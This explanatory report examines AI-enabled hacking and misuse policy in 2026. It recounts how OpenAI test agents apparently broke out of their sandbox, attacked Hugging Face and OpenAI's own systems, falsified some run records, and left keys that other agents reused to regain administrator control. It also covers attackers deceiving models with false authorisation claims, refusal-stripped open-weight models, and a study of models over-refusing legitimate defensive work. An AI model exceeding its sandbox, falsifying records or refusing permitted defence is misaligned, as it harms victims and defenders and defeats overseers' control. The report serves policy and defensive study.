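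When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, neither company knew who the attacker was. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking its internal systems. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI asked the company to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had.

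OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI needed nine days to find this last version, even though it owned the machines, the models and the records.

There is more public evidence about this attack than about most human ones, but it has limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and agreed on their questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Most of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' runs were extremely long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It was one of the two models involved, and they say it often made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the records also contained entries that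 agents had falsified, though these all appeared to be small tests. The report is fairly reliable on the dates and the rough number of agents, but less reliable on what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Whether these are the attackers to expect

The argument about careless actors centres on people who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or train a model without any. None of the five cases clearly fits. No outside attacker is known to have trained a model. ChaosGPT's maker and the espionage group both used closed commercial models and got around the safeguards. The attackers in Taiwan used free, publicly available agent software, but the technology site Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has identified the model behind it. The attackers reportedly told the model that the operation was an authorised test. If so, the model probably still refused some requests, since they would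 not have needed to lie to a model that never refuses.

Attackers may have found it easier to mislead a strong model than to run a weaker one themselves. But the publicly known cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its computers, and a private copy of an open-weight model has no provider that could notice an attack. Even with the full log, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether its attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. It found out only because OpenAI came forward. So the lack of a confirmed attack using a model stripped of its safeguards is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

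The most capable of the five attackers came from a test run by OpenAI, a leading laboratory. If a less careful actor is anyone who runs a capable model with fewer precautions than the leading developers claim to take, OpenAI was one in July 2026, at least inside its test environment. The term describes an activity better than an organisation, because a company can take less care with a strong model it is testing than with the weaker one it sells. OpenAI may not be alone, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

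The lag of several months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some protection against criminals who must wait until they can download a model. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the model that attacked it was unreleased and no defender could have obtained it in advance. A laboratory accident can therefore expose the public to a capability before defenders have had any lead time.

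A laboratory is still much easier to deal with than a criminal group once it has been identified. OpenAI could turn off its agents, lock away the weights and help its victim. A criminal group would have done none of this, and it would not have stopped at five datasets.

It is less clear whether the law treats the two differently. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control and led to his conviction under that act. He also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent matters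 to a court, but the staff who spent that week rebuilding servers had to respond the same way regardless of OpenAI's intent.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy, and that the old remedies of isolating whatever runs untrusted code and limiting what each credential can do still apply. That holds for most of what happened at Hugging Face and in Taiwan. The argument is less reassuring for OpenAI's sandbox, where agents found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Defenders can't repair flaws they haven't found, though good practice still limits how far an attacker gets after exploiting one.

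### Why none of them had to survive alone

None of these agents is known to have paid its own running costs or to have set up working copies of its model on other people's machines. They didn't need to, because Anthropic's customers paid for Claude and OpenAI paid for its own agents. The programs that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers only carried out commands sent from elsewhere, and Hugging Face removed them.

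However, the agents left keys and code on the shared server. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model came across these files and used them to regain administrator control. No agent had to stay running in between. A defender who stops every agent but leaves their files in place may face the same attack again.

These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent could survive without an operator. But they show that an attack can be serious without that ability, so defenders shouldn't assume that the danger starts only with self-replication.

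The easier a self-sustaining replicator would be to notice, the more strongly a lack of reports suggests that none is at large. A worm that doubled every day or two would soon be in thousands of networks, and somebody would almost certainly report it. An agent like the student's, which does honest work and pays its server bill, looks to the hosting company like any other customer. Suppose a defender starts with a 20% estimate that a replicator is at large. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2% if people would report a fast-spreading replicator 90% of the time, but only to about 18% if they would report a quiet, paying one 10% of the time.

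## Limiting who can build or obtain such a model

Each route to a model without safeguards needs its own barrier. Better data-centre security stops people from stealing weights, but not from downloading published ones. Nobody can recall published weights, so these barriers can at best delay the next, stronger model without safeguards, which helps defenders if they use the time to prepare.

| Measure | Route it blocks | Who must comply | Time it could buy | How failure would show |
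|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Altering an open-weight model | Every developer about to publish a strong model | Weeks for the test, longer if the result stops publication | Outsiders get a model to do something the testers could not |
| Withholding the most dangerous models | Altering an open-weight model | Every developer at that level | Until somebody publishes an equal | An equally strong model appears for download |
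| Protecting weights | Theft | Developers of leading closed models | Up to the usual lag of 4 to 7 months | Weights turn up online, or there may be no sign at all |
| Controlling chips | Training from scratch | Chip makers, exporters, data centres | Perhaps 2 to 6 months per major model | Smuggled chips, or strong models trained without US chips |
| Liability | Publication by companies | Companies that a court can reach | Depends on how many it persuades to hold back | Companies publish anyway and victims can't collect |
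| Agreements between states | Training and publication in the countries that sign | Governments and their developers | As long as the agreement holds | One side finds a secret project |
| Deterrence | Training by a rival state | Rival states | As long as repairs take after sabotage | A hidden project succeeds, or sabotage leads to war |

### Testing and withholding models

Testing a model before publication, including after malicious fine-tuning, helps only if the developer withholds the weights when the results cross an agreed limit. It is easier to find testers than to give them the power to block a release. When AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated break-in, neither could prohibit Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing it.

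The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, spares developers some paperwork if they publish a general-purpose model under an open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers that offer such a model in the EU, wherever they are based, must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

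The threshold is too high to cover every model that matters. Kimi K2.5 was only about half a year behind GPT-5, yet Epoch AI estimates that its training took a little over half the threshold number of operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, but it has to notice it first. The Act hardly applies to people who remove refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

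If a test persuades a developer to withhold its weights, the delay this gains depends on how many other developers publish theirs. Suppose another developer builds an equally strong model every month. If half of these developers publish, the first publication comes after two months on average. If a quarter publish, it comes after four months, and if one in twenty do, after twenty. Persuading a few more developers to withhold their weights therefore adds far more delay when nearly all the others already do than when many still publish.

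Liability law could deter some developers from publishing such models by making them pay for the harm their models do. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose publishing a model would earn a company $500 million, with a 1% chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a company worth $20 billion expects to lose only $200 million, so it still gains by publishing. Victims would also have to prove which model did the damage, and Hugging Face couldn't do that even with a full log of the attack.

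Distributors can also limit who obtains such a model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Distributors get less attention than the other two. A site such as Hugging Face could decline to host models whose refusals have been removed. This would take very little effort and would inconvenience casual users, though it wouldn't stop a determined group, which can remove the refusals itself.

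### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 alarmed both its competitors and the US government. By late July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, and lawmakers had proposed a compulsory "kill switch" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft stopped adding names.

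Much of the case for open weights is economic. They let a hospital, university or start-up build on a strong model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. Customers keep control of their data and can't be locked into one supplier. More companies can compete, which lowers costs and spreads the economic gains more widely.

On security, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They give three reasons not to prohibit them even so:

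- Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' in order to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
- Many outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software.
- Relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, and outsiders may not be able to tell when one has failed.

They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" rather than an assumption that closed systems are safer.

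In his 27 July reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the letter, which OpenAI and Google had signed.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This could happen whether or not the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret for its army. His second fear is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones because nobody can reliably add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the model. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't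 help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. A strong model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. If the weapon took three months and mass vaccination took two years, giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day would leave people exposed for 21 months.

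Both sides oppose a ban and accept targeted action against unlawful copying, so they are closer than the headlines suggested. They disagree about what should happen before a model is published. The signatories prefer to act on demonstrated harms, which works for closed models because a developer can withdraw them after the first accident. With open weights, thousands of people may already have the model by then. That is a strong argument for testing before release, at least in biology. The signatories have a better case in hacking, because a software fix can reach millions of computers in days.

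Others think the dispute focuses on the wrong danger. The Italian programmer who writes as antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading laboratory, as happened with OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten is neutral on open weights but wouldn't use political capital to ban them now, since closed models should give about six months' warning. That is reasonable if somebody will act on the warning, but less convincing for a biological weapon, because preparing a defence would take much longer than six months.

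### Stolen weights, copied answers and chips

To protect weights from theft, a developer can limit who may open the files, monitor its own staff and restrict how much data leaves the machines. Restricting outgoing data helps because the files are large. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 3.5 gigabytes of text a day, at four bytes per token. If the hardware caps outgoing data at that rate, copying 320 gigabytes of weights from that server takes about three months. A thief could use several servers at once, or an employee could carry a disk out, so the cap only works together with other precautions. If they all work, a would-be thief has to wait until someone releases an open-weight model.

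None of this prevents distillation. Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. One unnamed person told reporters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November.

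Chip controls slow developers at an earlier stage, when they train a new base model. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Under the rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify who uses their machines (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Exporters also need extra licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.

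The US restriction on Russia's and China's remote access to advanced chips starts at roughly the computing power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's Ukrainian-language report *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 330 chips would take about 17 months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. But they could run 66 copies of GLM-5.3 at once, and a handful would be enough to strip out its refusals. The rule therefore makes it hard to build a new flagship model but does very little about models people can already download.

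The first estimates of the delay come from people inside the companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and one insider thinks that could stretch to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027 instead of January. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the usual lag is 4 to 7 months, a five-month delay would lengthen it to 9 to 12 months, provided no other developer released a comparable model sooner.

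If US curbs on overseas computing delay some Chinese developers, others might well take their place. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas Nvidia chips more than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model and, according to Z.ai, matches models several times larger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with leading US models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make China's developers less vulnerable to such controls.

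Governments can also undo the delay by approving chip sales. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the speed assumed above, these chips could in principle have repeated Grok 4's training in about 16 days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip concerned, the H200. Members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them.

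The United States has otherwise been cautious about restricting Chinese AI developers. An official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to a listed company without a licence. But Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation either, according to the newsletter writer Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

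### Four problems of enforcement

Governments could decide to keep the strongest open-weight models from the public. Four problems with this were already apparent early in 2025, and each looks somewhat different now.

A restriction on publishing models has to be global, because a model published in one country is available everywhere. This problem has become worse because several of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and neither American nor European law can stop Moonshot from publishing in China. Chip controls are a partial exception, since the United States can attach conditions to American chips wherever they are. But companies quickly look for ways around such controls, as Moonshot did when it sought computing power in Europe.

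Governments also have little time to act. Epoch AI's earlier estimates suggested that they would have less than a year between a closed model first showing a worrying capability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag is now 4 to 7 months on most measures. By comparison, a member of Congress introduced a bill against remote access to chips in 2025, the House passed it in January 2026, and the Commerce Department issued its rule in November. Some data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Moonshot released two major models in 2026 before the rule took effect.

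But governments can act quickly when they want to. The rule came 18 days after the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributes the rule to that scandal. Governments might respond differently to a dangerous test result than to a scandal about chips, but the episode suggests that they should have a draft rule ready.

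A developer can avoid a repeat of the LLaMA leak by sharing weights with nobody outside the company. Distillation has since become a more important kind of leak, and the delay to GLM-5.5 is mild evidence that a developer can slow it down. Theft is harder to judge, because a spy agency that steals weights has every reason to keep it secret.

The last problem is that possession is hard to police. Decades of enforcement have failed to make pirated films or images of child abuse unavailable, even though the penalties for the latter are severe. A model with 27 billion weights fits on a cheap memory stick. To find every copy, the police would have to search private computers on a huge scale, which no open society is likely to accept unless a catastrophe happens first.

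Governments could police large-scale use far more easily than possession. Anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a large model needs a data centre, which has an address and customer records. The American rule already makes some data centres check their customers, though for trade and national security reasons. Similar checks everywhere would hinder a criminal group that rents hundreds of chips, but they would miss a small model on a home computer, so they would become less effective as small models improve.

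### The argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the hardest version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb by passing electricity through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists couldn't have known in advance that making one would be harder than that.

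Bostrom argues that civilisation in its present condition couldn't survive the discovery of a technology that made mass destruction easy. In that condition, he says, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. If there is also no defence against the technology, the remaining remedy is to stop every attempt before it succeeds. In his extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software looks for forbidden activity and alerts human officers.

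Bostrom treats the argument as a reason to consider this system if such a technology appears, not as a recommendation to build it now. He acknowledges that the system could make tyranny far more durable. Critics think this danger is more certain than the one the system is meant to prevent. Whoever controlled the cameras could use them against political opponents, and one successful break-in would give an attacker access to footage of everyone.

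False alarms are a more practical objection. Suppose one person in a million would misuse a dangerous model, or about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each would-be misuser it catches. Officers would have to investigate all of them in time to prevent an attack.

The argument also depends on defence being hopeless. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 to develop defensive technologies faster so that societies need less central control. That seems clearly preferable for hacking, since defenders can repair software. An easily made pandemic weapon would be closer to Bostrom's black ball. But even then, checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA would intrude on far fewer people than a camera on everyone.

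### Agreements and threats between states

The agreements in place in December 2026 mostly concern what companies and armies do with their own models. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is what led to the attack on Hugging Face.

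The Accord is voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it, but it could still gain some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign, and that expectation matters in a negligence lawsuit. Congress could go further with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would expand safety incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

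The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the presidents met on 19 November, he said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not mention any limit on publishing model weights.

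Sharing test methods is a much smaller commitment than accepting the results as binding. Chip controls may also make binding tests harder to agree on. China's foreign ministry said the November rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised countermeasures. Amodei wants both tight chip controls and Chinese participation in compulsory testing. He thinks China could agree to the testing because it doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either. He may be right, but China would have to cooperate with the country that is restricting its access to chips.

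If agreement fails, states can threaten one another. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this, mutual assured AI malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each state would hold back from seeking decisive superiority through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and eventually bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already close to this situation, because data centres are large and easy to damage.

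The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can find the project and stop it. If they have a 90% chance of detecting it and a 90% chance of sabotaging it once detected, it has a 19% chance of surviving. If the chance of detection falls to 50%, the chance of survival rises to 55%. States also need to agree roughly on which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend making the steps of escalation clear, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

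Detection is the weakest part of a plan to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage. Spies can count chips, but satellite photographs can't reveal a better training method, and a state could split its training among several sites. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a project that improves a little every week. The target might treat the bombing of a data centre as an act of war. Even successful sabotage only delays the project and gives its owner a reason to hide the next one better. The incident channel agreed by Washington and Beijing could help a little by letting each side ask whether a failure was an accident.

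None of this deters a criminal group or a lone enthusiast with a downloaded model, because they have no data centre to bomb and a foreign government may not know they exist. Destroying one machine leaves every other copy of the model intact, and someone who wants mass destruction may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this, and propose keeping chips and weights from terrorists instead. For models whose weights are already public, only the chips can still be controlled, and the smaller models can run on a single chip.

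## Equipping defenders before attackers

Chip controls, delayed releases and better-guarded weights give defenders time. The main way to use that time is early access, in which a developer gives a strong new model first to the people who maintain important software. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run large early-access programmes in 2026. So far, their models have found flaws much faster than people have repaired them.

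### Using the lag to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that society needs to adapt to advanced AI as well as control what the models can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner built on this idea, arguing that society has to adapt before each new ability becomes widespread. The first model with a given ability is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it soon falls. Governments might be able to restrict the newest models to a few organizations, but keeping a particular ability, such as the skill to hack a power grid, from everyone else would require increasingly intrusive controls over time.

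Toner therefore proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back strong open-weight models, and testers can do so by recognising dangerous abilities sooner. She concedes the buffer may still be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

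*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", a way to decide who should get which hacking abilities. Low-risk abilities would be promoted widely, access to riskier ones would be managed, and the most dangerous would be denied by default, while defenders would still get priority. Toner's buffer is broader because it also includes measures that need no AI, such as training a water company's staff or planning how to recover from an attack.

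### What the programmes have found and repaired

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Within a month the initial group of about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of Firefox, but Anthropic's update gives no repair total for all the partners.

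In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software and reports flaws to the people who maintain each project, often as volunteers. The Decoder (2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

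| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Findings the firms confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unrepaired tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

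Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck (2026) had counted 202 in September, so the ledger gained 15 in about two months. Nobody has explained the difference between 217 and Anthropic's count of 629, but both figures are small compared with the number of reports.

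A low repair rate could mean that maintainers are overwhelmed or that many of the reports don't deserve a repair. There is evidence for both. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write repairs. But Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

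The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). This may explain why the rate seems to conflict with Stenberg's experience. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the outside review. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complains that outsiders have to take the company's word for too much, and disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

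OpenAI admits more defenders and gives them different levels of access. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, people who prove that they do security work get a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a wider programme that includes GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders and Codex Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. By June, people had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed. Software had classified over 500,000 as fixed, but that count depends on how accurately it detects repairs. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so its repair rate can't be calculated and compared with Anthropic's.

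| Programme | Who takes part | Flaws found | Flaws repaired | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Over 10,000 serious ones in the first month | 271 in one Firefox version; no total | Not given |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | Maintainers of 680 projects receive reports | 6,009 confirmed | 629 | Two weeks on average for serious flaws, as of May |
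| Codex Security | Owners of more than 30,000 codebases | Not given | Over 70,000, by people's count | Not given |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's open-source scheme | More than 30 projects | Hundreds of issues to review in a five-day sprint | Dozens of patches | Some within the five days |

Most defenders had to prepare for attacks at the level of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a weaker model, because OpenAI considered Astra too dangerous to give them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability and gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model. In September Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities.

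Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Companies used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to repair over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. By November, open-source maintainers had repaired less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports. Open-source projects rarely have the staff to work that fast. OpenAI cites a study of widely used projects in which 94% had fewer than ten developers writing over 90% of the new code.

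### One flaw from discovery to installation

Suppose Mythos Preview finds a serious flaw on 10 April in an open-source library used by a hospital's patient records system. A security firm confirms the flaw and reports it on 24 April. The maintainers release a patch two weeks later, on 8 May, in line with Anthropic's average. The hospital tests the patch and installs it on 7 June.

The process takes 58 days. If an open-weight model that can find the same flaw reaches attackers on 7 August, four months after Glasswing began, the hospital is safe with two months to spare.

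Most flaws will take longer than the two-week average, which can only include flaws that maintainers had already repaired by late May and so leaves out the slow ones. Between May and November, the security firms reviewed about 27 findings a day. By November, about 28,000 findings had been neither reviewed nor sent to a maintainer, and reviewing them at that pace would take almost three years. Maintainers repaired about three flaws a day, so repairing the ones already reported to them would take nearly four years.

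These figures aren't forecasts, because serious flaws go to the front of the queue and many reports will turn out to need no repair. But a dangerous flaw that waits its turn in either queue could easily still be unfixed when attackers have a model that can find it. Money for maintainers would help more than a model that finds flaws twice as fast, which would only make the queues longer. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants for this purpose from AI and technology companies. That would be about $2,800 for each of the roughly 4,460 reports still waiting, though the grants also have to cover everyone else's reports.

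A patch also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what the flaw was. They then no longer need a model capable of finding it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers know of at least one operation in which agents turn a new patch into a working attack with no human help. In the example, the hospital's danger therefore begins on 8 May, when the patch comes out. If attackers need two days to build an attack, they have four weeks to use it before the hospital installs the patch.

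Flaws in software maintained by volunteers mostly wait for people to review and repair them, while for software maintained by a well-staffed company, the slow part is getting the patch installed. In November, Oracle and the OpenJDK project repaired a flaw in Java within hours of its details leaking. But organisations had to replace Java wherever they ran it, including inside every packaged copy of an application, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. None of the programmes' published figures measure how long installation takes, which is the biggest gap in the evidence about whether the programmes work.

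Keeping flaws secret until a patch is ready gives defenders less time than it used to. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing it. But Hackaday reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other machines, has seen several cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher then found the same flaw independently. The team now plans to release patches more often instead of saving them up. Sometimes defenders have no lead time. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before the maker released a patch.

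Defenders don't have to repair every flaw at once. By mid-November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws isn't growing from year to year. These figures are a good reason to repair the listed flaws first, but they are a weaker reason to worry less about attacks, because the list covers only those that somebody has noticed. The list could also grow quickly if strong models make exploits easy to write.

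Comparing the number of flaws found with the number repaired is still the best available way to judge early access, provided serious flaws count for more. By late May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had reported. That is 14%, compared with 6% of all reports, which suggests maintainers were sensibly prioritizing serious flaws, though most of those remained unrepaired.

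### When safeguards refuse defenders

Defenders trying to understand malware ask much the same questions as people trying to write it, so a model trained to refuse attackers will also refuse some defenders.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often. They analysed 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a legitimate defender. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them overall, but the rate varied widely between tasks:

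| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Words such as "exploit" and "payload" nearly tripled the refusal rate, from 11.2% to 30.5%. Telling the model that the work was authorised also seemed to increase refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed permission and 11.6% of the rest. People may mention permission mainly when a request sounds dangerous, which could explain part of the gap, but the models refused only 13.7% of these requests when Campbell and colleagues rewrote them without the claim. Attackers often lie about having permission, so a model may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

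All three models date from 2024, and the researchers' software counted an answer as a refusal if it was too vague to be useful. The percentages may not hold for current models, but refusals are still a problem. Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates, and Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate July's break-in.

Refusals hinder automated defence more than human defenders, because a person can reword a refused question, while an agent may stop. At the refusal rates in the study, an agent that needs one answer about malware and one about hardening would get both only 37% of the time, assuming the refusals are independent. Attackers who have removed their model's safeguards don't face these refusals.

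Verified access checks who the user is before the work starts, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a claim in the request is true. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, activity records and human oversight among the possible precautions. Approved security companies use the models on their customers' behalf but can't give those customers direct access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even verified users from creating malware or testing systems without permission.

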